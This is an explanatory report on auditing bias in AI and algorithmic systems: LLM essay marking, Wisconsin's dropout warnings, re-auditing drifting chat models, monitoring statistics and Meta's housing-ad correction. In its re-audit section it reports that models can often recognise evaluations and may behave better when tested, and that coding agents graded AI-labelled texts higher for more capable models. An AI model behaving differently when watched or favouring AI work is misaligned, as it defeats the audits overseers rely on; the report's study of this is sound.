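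### Why a gap in marks is hard to interpret

ETS, an American testing organisation, compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 13,121 essays and found that GPT-4o's fell further below the human marks for Asian American students than for other students. The Hechinger Report cautioned that this one study did not prove bias against them. FutureEd noted that an older ETS system, e-rater, had instead inflated the marks of test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

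A gap like this can arise even if the model gives identical essays identical marks. In *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, an AI system marked weak university work too generously and strong work too harshly. Suppose a model moves every mark halfway towards 3.5 on a six-point scale. An essay that deserves 5 gets 4.25, and one that deserves 3 gets 3.25. A group with a larger share of strong essays therefore loses more points on average. FutureEd suggests that ChatGPT might be fairer to Asian Americans if told to award more sixes, which fits this explanation.

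An auditor can check for this effect by comparing groups only among essays with the same human mark. Yang and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found a difference by first language. But the check relies on the human marks being fair, and they may not be.

David Quinn, a researcher at the University of Southern California, gave American teachers a second-grade story in which the writer's brother was called either Connor or Dashawn. About 35% of teachers judged the Connor version to be at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the otherwise identical Dashawn version, according to The Hechinger Report. German teachers seem to rate minority students more generously. *Discrimination in Grading?* (2026) compared their ratings with anonymously marked tests and found that the gap between ethnic minority and majority students was smaller in the ratings than in the tests. If an auditor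 compared an even-handed model with those ratings, the model would look biased against minority students.

Using several human markers helps to separate the machine's bias from theirs. Suppose three teachers, who do not see the students' names, and a model all mark the same essays:

| Invented example | Native speakers, average mark | Second-language writers, average mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
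| Model | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Teacher 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Teacher 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Teacher 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The extra gap is the model's gap minus the teacher's. It is 0.4 points compared with teacher 1 or 2 and zero compared with teacher 3. An auditor who used only teacher 3 would find no extra gap. With all three, the auditor can see that the model and teacher 3 both mark second-language writers down more than teachers 1 and 2 do, and look for what in the essays accounts for the difference. If the teachers also mark some essays with names attached, any change in their gaps would show the effect of the names.

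How closely an AI agrees with human marking can depend on which human marker it is compared with. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The AI's kappa was 0.37 with one human marker and 0.02 with another. A second model is a poor substitute for a second person because the two models could easily share a bias. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), language models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people.

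Auditors also need to include essays on which the human markers disagree. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models on French exams and found no bias by first language or gender where the human markers largely agreed, but some bias where they disagreed. A model's mark is often hardest to check on the essays that divide the markers.

Whether features of second-language writing should affect a mark depends on what the assessment is meant to measure, so an auditor cannot settle the question by using more markers. A French certificate tests command of French, so errors of tense should count. In a history essay, they arguably should not count unless they obscure the meaning. A school can make this choice explicit by giving separate marks for language and argument, and can then check whether second-language writers also lose points for argument when the content is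 the same.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A dropout prediction, unlike an essay mark, turns out right or wrong within a few years. Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 features, including race, family income and test scores, to give each middle school student a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of graduating from high school on time. It labeled students "high risk" if their score was below 78.5 even after allowing for a margin of error. About 11% of students got this label each year.

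*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the dropout-risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with just under 70% of those rated high-risk. The system therefore ranked students sensibly, but most of its high-risk warnings were false alarms.

In April 2023 the news site The Markup reported that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for white ones. Perdomo and colleagues found a different disparity. White students with a score of about 35 and non-white students with a score of about 60 both had an 80% chance of graduating. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white students before non-white students at equal risk.

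Both complaints can be true because the groups graduated on time at different rates. In 2019–20, about 94% of white students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin did so. As with Amsterdam's first model, the group in which the predicted outcome is more common, here not graduating on time, can have a higher false positive rate even when the warnings about its members are more often right.

Which disparity matters more depends on whether the label helps. If it brings tutoring, students ranked too low on the list miss that help. A label that only lowers expectations harms the students who are given it needlessly. Students told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatising.

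Perdomo and colleagues estimated the benefit of the high-risk label by comparing students just below the cut-off with students just above it. The two groups were nearly alike apart from the label, so the label would probably be the cause of any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. It raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have done nothing or helped a good deal. The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off and is weak evidence of the effect on those with the lowest scores.

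One possible reason for the unclear result is that a school cannot tell from a score alone what to do. The state offered training and advised schools to start with high-risk students. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state set no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did.

The system's doubtful benefit also matters legally. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, explains that under the civil rights standard, a government body that uses race must tailor that use narrowly to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but the argument for using race is much weaker if the system does not prevent dropout.

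Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. Once a model included the features of a student's school and district, adding the student's own data improved its predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Directing help to such schools would avoid labelling individual children and require less personal data, but it could miss a struggling student at a successful school. The researchers warn that the result depends on Wisconsin's segregation and may not apply to a place like New York City.

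The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, and told districts to rely on local data. It said it wanted to develop tools that better met schools' needs, and did not mention bias. In August 2026 the department was still evaluating the system's future, according to its website.

### What a school can test

Wisconsin had years of data on hundreds of thousands of students, but a teacher may have only 28 students, three of them learning English, which is far too few to compare average marks. Many schools also lack the necessary group labels, or have privacy reasons not to share them with a software company. The exam data in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) contain no demographic information, which protects the students but prevents anyone from using the data to compare groups.

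Testing a marking tool by changing the description of the student avoids both problems, because it does not require the school's own students. A district could take several hundred essays from a public collection and run each through its tool twice, changing only the student's description or name. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a suitable set of about 24,000 essays with human marks and labels for race, gender, income and English-learner status. Tan and colleagues found that the feedback patterns in their study became fairly stable at about 300 essays per description. That is too much for one teacher to read closely, but a district or vendor could manage it.

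The district would have to use the tool's real settings and try several prompts, since *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* found severe undermarking that a test with a single prompt would miss. A model may have seen public essays and their marks during training, so a smaller set of local essays, with the names removed and marked by two or three teachers, would provide a useful check.

Schools often rely on teachers to catch the remaining errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would catch a wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with every answer labelled right or wrong and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

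When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' own marks were still 1.39 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had proposed it. If they thought AI had proposed it, the gap was an estimated 0.30 points (22%) larger. When the proposed mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. The experiment did not vary the student's background, but it suggests that teachers may be worse at correcting an AI tool that marks second-language writers too harshly than one that praises them too much.

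Goulas and two colleagues designed a further trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), to test the two problems together. They planned to give 3,000 teachers the same student's work under different names, with or without an AI assistant. In the meantime, a school could ask teachers to choose a mark before seeing the model's, and keep a record of both.

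## Language models audited again after a year of updates, and how a re-audit is run

Upstart could retest its lending model before each release because it built the model itself. But when a school, bank or employer uses a chat model over the internet, the provider decides when the model changes, and the customer may not notice.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked how long a bias audit of a language model stays accurate. Facchini gave models from five providers the same investment decision in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, collecting 248,400 answers over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available under the same name a year later, and its overall pattern of preferences had changed.

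### One pitch and 216 founders

Each prompt contained a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a short profile of its founder. The model had to decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder, using 36 names chosen to suggest a man or woman who was white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Combining the 36 names with three countries and two levels of prestige gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 answers per run.

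Facchini measured each preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

For the surviving model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Facchini requested the same dated version both times and used identical prompts. In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average (d = 0.47). A year later the premium was €12,966 (d = 0.37). A preference for French names over white American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities compared with American ones had shrunk by 60% and 79%.

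Whether these changes count as significant depends on what the test treats as one observation. If every answer counts separately, all four are significant. But the answers come from only 36 names, six of them French, and six other French names might have given a different result. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test based on names, with the Holm correction for testing nine preferences at once. Under this correction, no change can count as significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.0056. The smallest was 0.015, for French names, so no single change passed. A joint test of all nine did pass (p = 0.005). The preferences had therefore probably changed as a group, but the data are not enough to identify which ones.

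Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again five weeks later and found no detectable difference, with an elite premium of 0.38. The change over the year is therefore less likely to be ordinary variation between runs. For three of the nine preferences, however, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks.

### What the replacement models did

Every model in the study favoured founders from elite universities. This preference appeared in all 16 runs, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. The table compares each 2025 model with the successor its provider offered in September 2026.

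| Provider | Elite premium, 2025 model | Elite premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 (d = 0.47) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

The two measures moved in opposite directions for OpenAI and Mistral. Mistral's premium fell in euros, but its d more than doubled because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 with the old model to €39,000 with the new one. An auditor who reported only one measure could describe the same replacement as an improvement or a setback, depending on which one they chose.

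Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant under the strictest correction. Its premium also shifted from how much founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new model funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so a re-audit that looked only at them would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

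Elite education is not a protected trait, and a premium for it may be economically justified. Facchini does not call the premium unfair, and chose it because it was large and common enough to track over time. All 16 runs also favoured founders with female names, and sex is a protected trait. DeepSeek's preference for women grew from 0.19 to 0.54. Karvonen and Marks also found a preference for women in hiring.

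In October, Facchini gave six models five more pitches, for businesses such as a health company and a consumer marketplace. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other five models, the premium varied across pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, so an audit with a single pitch gives a poor estimate of its size.

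The evidence that replacement models behave differently is stronger than the evidence that a model changed behind the same name. Facchini's 2025 records do not include which model answered each request, and for GPT-4.1 no billing record survives to confirm which model was used. Three of the four replacement comparisons also span a year, so they mix the effect of the new model with the effect of time. Facchini repeated each run only once, which is too little to estimate normal variation. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, and Facchini cannot tell whether that change was lasting. Facchini also formed the main hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds, did not check which gender and origin people associate with the names, and tested only one kind of decision.

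### Changes the customer may not see

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which an audit result can go out of date. One is version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example its safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same parameters but a new safety filter.

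In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, and Google announced the change in its changelog but not in the responses. An auditor who sees only the responses cannot distinguish the two kinds of drift, so Facchini does not claim to know what happened to GPT-4.1.

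Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave.

| | Stated notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not yet retiring (Claude Fable 5.1) |
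| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date published (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Providers publish their notice periods in online documentation that they can edit at any time, and none of the public contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. Large customers may negotiate better terms. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the problem, because it decides when to change the model.

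### Bias results published with each release

Customers may not be able to rely on the provider's own tests of each new model, because the provider may not publish them. In July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major models, including a discussion of fairness and bias. According to Fortune (2025), Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report, apparently breaking that promise.

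Anthropic publishes the same kinds of bias test from one release to the next. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity, the same three headings as in a card from that June. The four models in the September card answered 98.6% to 100% of questions correctly on BBQ's ambiguous stories, so this part of the test can hardly show further improvement. They answered 72.4% to 89.9% correctly on the stories that contain the answer.

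These scores are easier to compare within the card than between cards. Anthropic updated its BBQ software before the September release and warns that results for earlier models therefore differ slightly from those in previous cards. Even within one table, models may have run under different settings, because Anthropic switches off step-by-step reasoning only where it can.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns readers that they should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It reran some earlier models for comparison, but these may have been later versions than the ones it first released. It also dropped two security tests on which recent models score near the maximum. The card's chapters on harmful requests, jailbreaks, health and factual errors contain no test of demographic bias.

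Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) notes that the company may update a card after publication, for example with new evaluations, so a customer who wants to compare releases should save a dated copy.

A laboratory can reasonably drop a test that every model passes, but doing so ends the series of comparable results. Even a consistent BBQ series would reveal little about how a model ranks job applicants, because models that do well when a question names a group can still respond to indirect cues. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that deployers run their own tests, since they are closer to the people affected. It also calls on providers to study how their development choices affect fairness and to disclose whom they serve, or at least to release enough information for outside researchers to do this work.

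### Preparing a re-audit

A deployer should re-audit when the model, the prompt, the users or the purpose changes, and also at regular intervals, since a provider may change a model without announcing it. Some laws add other triggers. Facchini recommends starting a new audit when a provider sends a retirement notice or redirects requests to another model, instead of leaving the matter to the IT department.

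A re-audit begins with a written description of the use and the harm. An employer might write that the model recommends applicants for interview, and that the harm is a qualified person not getting one. This determines what to measure. In Facchini's investment task, both the decision and the amount matter, because a founder can lose out through either. The description also helps a deployer with many uses set priorities. *HALF* (2025), a bias benchmark, weights bias three times as heavily in uses where it can do severe harm as in uses such as summarising the news.

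The next step is to build a fixed set of test cases and keep its wording exactly the same from one audit to the next, because even small changes can affect the score. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes ten interchangeable ways of displaying answer choices and says that picking any one of them is arbitrary. If the format and the model both change between audits, the auditor can't tell which change affected the score.

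A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time because developers may train later models on it, or tune their models until they pass. The auditor should add fresh cases each time and run them on both the old and the new model while both are available. If the new model does well on the old cases and badly on the fresh ones, it was probably trained or tuned on the old ones.

Fresh cases should also look like real work, because models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result does not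 show how often models consider the question unprompted.

A model that recognises a bias test might behave better than usual. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by editing the activations linked to recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test differs from acting on it, and cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. These findings don't prove that models hide demographic bias during tests, but they are a good reason to build test cases from the deployer's own past prompts, which look less like a benchmark than a BBQ story does.

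The auditor then records, with every answer, the date, the model requested, the model the provider reports using, the settings and the full prompt. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the 2025 files had survived. The auditor also records the rule for handling badly formatted answers. In Facchini's study, 251 answers broke the required format, and in one model they clustered among certain kinds of founder. Discarding them could have biased the estimate, although the effect here was tiny.

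### Separating a real change from noise

Running each case several times reduces only one source of uncertainty. Suppose an employer submits the same résumés under two names and measures the gap in how often the model recommends an interview. The standard error of the average gap is:

standard error = √[s² ÷ n + r² ÷ (n × m)]

Here n is the number of résumés, m is the number of repeats, s is how much the true gap varies between résumés, and r is how much the measured gap for one résumé varies between repeats. If s is 12 percentage points and r is 30, then 100 résumés with one run each give a standard error of 3.2 points. With 25 repeats, it falls to 1.3. Increasing the repeats to 250 reduces it only to 1.2, while using 400 résumés with 25 repeats reduces it to 0.7. For the same reason, Facchini's 5,400 answers were not enough to determine what had happened to six French names.

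The auditor should compare the old and new versions before the switch, on the same cases and over the same days. Querying the two in random order prevents a temporary problem with the service from affecting only one of them. For each résumé, the auditor subtracts the old version's gap from the new version's. As in Upstart's comparison of lending models, this cancels the variation that both versions share.

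A small test will rarely find a difference between versions, so a result of "no significant difference" does not establish that the new version is safe. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. The employer first decides how much change it can accept, say 3 points in either direction, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change. If the interval runs from −1 to 2, the new version passes. If it runs from −3 to 6, the difference is not significant, but the gap could have widened by 6 points, so the employer needs more cases. With a limit of 0.20 on Cohen's d, Facchini could rule out a change that large in five of GPT-4.1's nine preferences, but none passed with a limit of 0.10.

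The employer also needs a limit on the total gap. If each update widens the gap by 2 points, every version can pass a comparison with the one before it, but after five updates the gap is 10 points wider.

Fixes need retesting along with the model, because an instruction that works on one model may fail on another. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade texts. Both gave higher marks to texts labelled as the work of a more capable AI model. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

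### How many real decisions a test needs

Once the new version is in use, the deployer compares real outcomes by group, which can reveal proxies and changes in the applicants that the test cases missed. This takes more people than many deployers expect. To detect a difference between selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

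Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80%. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, takes about 390 people per group. Detecting half that gap, 50% against 45%, takes about 1,560 per group.

Groups are rarely the same size. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the employer needs about 215 people from group B and nine times as many from group A, or roughly 2,150 in total. At 180 applicants a month, that takes about a year. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1's users three months' notice, so an employer of this size would have to choose a replacement using its test cases and check real outcomes only later.

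### Checking every month

A deployer that waits a year for enough data could leave a serious bias in place that whole time, but checking every month produces more false alarms. If the system is fair and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 12 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A team that gets a false alarm about every other year may start to ignore real ones.

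The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by 12 and test each month at 0.42%. This controls false alarms, but a gap in one month's data then has to be very large to be detected. Adding each month's data to the earlier months and testing the growing total usually works better. These tests share data, so they are not independent, but repeating them still raises the risk. Testing the total each quarter for a year at the 5% level gives a 13% chance of a false alarm.

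Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. Medical researchers use them to decide whether to stop a drug trial early. If an auditor plans four equally spaced looks, one method sets the limit for z at 2.36 for every look, instead of 1.96. Another starts with a strict limit and relaxes it, using 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02. The second method catches only huge gaps early on but loses little power at the end. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

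Monitoring often has no planned end, and some statistical tests stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. One such test works like a series of bets. Suppose the employer keeps submitting new résumés, each under a name from group A and a name from group B, and counts only the cases where the model recommends one version and not the other. If the model is fair, it should favor each group in about half of these cases. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 each time the model favors group A and by 0.8 each time it favors group B.

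For a fair model, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. If group A wins 90 of the first 150 cases, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the auditor can flag possible bias. To detect bias in either direction, the auditor keeps a second score with the multipliers swapped and raises the threshold for both to 40.

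This freedom means the test needs more evidence to reach a conclusion. An ordinary test with one look would already have given a z of 2.4 on the same 150 cases, well above the significance threshold of 1.96. The guarantee also requires new cases, since running the same résumé repeatedly would mostly measure the model's reaction to that résumé.

### When nobody recorded the group

Every test of real outcomes requires data on which group each person belongs to, and many deployers don't have it. Pymetrics had no recorded race for about 60% of applicants, and Upstart's monitor had to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

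Errors in such estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, the model selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the estimates are right for 80% of each group. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their selection rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%. The rate for those labelled B is 42%. The measured impact ratio is 0.88 instead of 0.80. The auditor would also need about 1,080 people per group to detect the smaller gap, nearly three times as many as with correct labels.

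The error can also make the measured gap too wide. This happens if the method recognises members of group B mainly when they live in poor districts, and the model rejects more people from those districts. An auditor can check for this by asking a random sample of people for their group and comparing their answers with the estimates.

Asking people directly is more accurate, but some will not answer. The deployer should ask for the information separately from the application, explain why it is needed, and keep the answers away from the model and anyone making decisions. Because the deployer knows everyone's outcome, it can compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not. A large difference would be a sign that the measured gap may not hold for the whole group.

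A small school or business that can do none of this can still run name-swapping tests, which need no group data about real people.

### Limits, a decision-maker and a way back

The deployer should decide before the test how it will respond to each result, because an inconvenient result is then harder to explain away. An employer might investigate if the impact ratio falls below 0.9, and stop using the model for that job if the ratio is below 0.8 and the sequential test has raised an alarm. Davis, Walsh and Matheny found no settled guidance on when a widening gap between groups justifies pausing a medical model, so a hospital has to choose its own limits.

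One named person should have the authority to stop the model. Otherwise, in a large organisation, the analysts who find a gap may have to persuade a department that depends on the tool to stop using it. People who use the model every day also need a way to report problems and should hear when it changes. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that clinicians may notice a failing tool before monitoring detects the problem.

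Finally, the deployer needs a fallback. The obvious choice is the old version, which should stay available until the new one has passed its tests and been in use for a while. This may be impossible if a provider hosts the model. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and no customer can return to it after that. The deployer can prepare a second model or a process without AI, but it has to test that alternative for bias too, since people can also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

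## Meta's housing advertisements, measured every four months under a court settlement

A 2022 court settlement required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to meet limits it had agreed with the US government. Meta compared the people who saw each housing ad with those who could have seen it, and an outside firm checked the figures every four months. Employers, schools and hospitals that re-audit a system usually choose their own limits and check their own results. Meta met the limits in all five reports listed on the Justice Department's case page. Independent researchers ran the same ads with and without Meta's correction and found that the correction narrowed the gaps between groups but also reduced the number of people each ad reached.

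### Skewed audiences from neutral targeting

A Facebook ad can reach a skewed audience in two ways. The advertiser may leave a group out when choosing whom to target, or Facebook's software may show the ad to only some of the people targeted. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the company dealt with the first problem after a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations. Advertisers in the United States can no longer target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

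The second problem comes from the auction that decides which ad a person sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula Meta uses to rank the competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord bids 200 cents per click on an ad with a quality score worth 1 cent, and the strongest rival ad is worth 6 cents. If Meta's model predicts that a woman has a 3% chance of clicking, the landlord's ad is worth 7 cents (200 × 0.03 + 1) and wins. If it predicts 2% for a man, the ad is worth 5 cents and loses. The ad therefore goes to women, even though the landlord targeted both sexes equally.

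In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It was the first federal case under that law to challenge algorithmic bias, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The government objected to Meta's ad delivery and to two targeting practices. One let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits. The other used a model to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

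Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. The tool found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and Sapiezynski and colleagues had found that it still produced demographically biased audiences despite the 2019 settlement. Meta also agreed to build a system to correct bias in which users were actually shown housing ads.

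### Measuring an audience and adjusting the bids

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) started running on US housing ads in January 2023. It works with impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad. The system first estimates each group's share of the eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. Once enough people have seen the ad, it calculates each group's share of the actual impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

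variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, meaning one impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

The system then raises or lowers the bid. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that the system learned to do this by trial and error on past data. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person about to see an ad, but not that person's sex or race. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.3 for the man would raise the ad's value to 6.2 cents, enough to win. Multiplying it by 0.8 for the woman would lower the value to 5.8 cents, and the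 ad would lose. Both changes bring the audience closer to balance, but only the higher bid shows the ad to someone who would otherwise have missed it.

To calculate the eligible shares, the system weights each user by the number of ads that person saw in the previous 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men saw 60% of those ads, the eligible shares are 60% and 40%, and an ad delivered equally to both sexes has a variance of 0.1. Imana and colleagues say the weights count all ads, while the outside reviewer says they count housing ads. Counting housing ads would be more troubling, because past bias in those ads would become part of the standard for judging new ones.

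### What the targets allowed

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages. From the end of 2023, 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. For a stricter limit of 5%, the targets were 84.5% by sex and 61.0% by estimated race. Ads with at least 300 impressions had separate, slightly lower targets.

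A 10% limit still allows a large difference between groups. In the 40/60 example, men see two thirds as many impressions as women. In a hiring test, that would be an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the usual warning threshold of 0.8. With a variance of 5%, the split would be 45/55 and the ratio 0.82.

The limit protects small groups even less. Suppose Black users make up 10% of an eligible audience but receive none of an ad's impressions, and the other groups split that 10%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the ad passes. The system may do much better than this on average, but the target alone would not reveal such a case.

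### Estimating race from surname and postcode

Users tell Meta their sex but not their race, so Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname in US Census data, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white American to live in a particular ZIP code. For someone with that surname in that ZIP code, the odds of being Black are 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 1, or a 57% chance.

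Upstart's monitor would have counted this person as 57% Black and 43% white. Meta instead assigns a person to a group if the probability that they belong to it is above 50%, and otherwise leaves the person out of the race calculation. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

The choice of a 50% cut-off can greatly affect the result. For the first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the consultancy Guidehouse tested the system on invented users and ads. With a 50% cut-off and no added noise, 96.0% of the ads were within the 10% limit. With a 60% cut-off, which would leave out the person in the example, only 59.5% were. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because researchers and banks commonly use cut-offs between 50% and 60%. The invented ads had random audiences, so the effect on real ads could be much smaller.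 Still, the choice of cut-off within the range Guidehouse considered reasonable could plausibly have decided whether Meta met its targets for race.

### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a coded identifier, the dates, the eligible and actual impressions for each group, and the variance Meta had calculated. It recalculated every variance and counted how many ads were within each limit. The table gives the results at the 10% limit for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

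| Reporting period | Sex, target | Sex, result | Estimated race, target | Estimated race, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| September–December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| May–August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta also met the targets for May to August 2023, the period missing from the table.

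In all four periods in the table, Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied, so the match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but not errors in the totals. Guidehouse had no user-level records to check the totals against, which is why it built the invented data. It also ran no ads of its own and received no information on what advertisers paid.

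The invented data did help expose a real fault. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users. According to the third report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), Meta was following up on a sampling test when it discovered that its software often returned too few people. In late 2023, only 73% of samples were full size. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

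Guidehouse treated 385 users as a large enough sample because it gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but that margin is as wide as the stricter variance limit. A full sample of 6,000 would have a margin of about 1.3 points. Guidehouse also estimated how far samples of 385 or fewer could have inflated the results and found that Meta would still have met every target.

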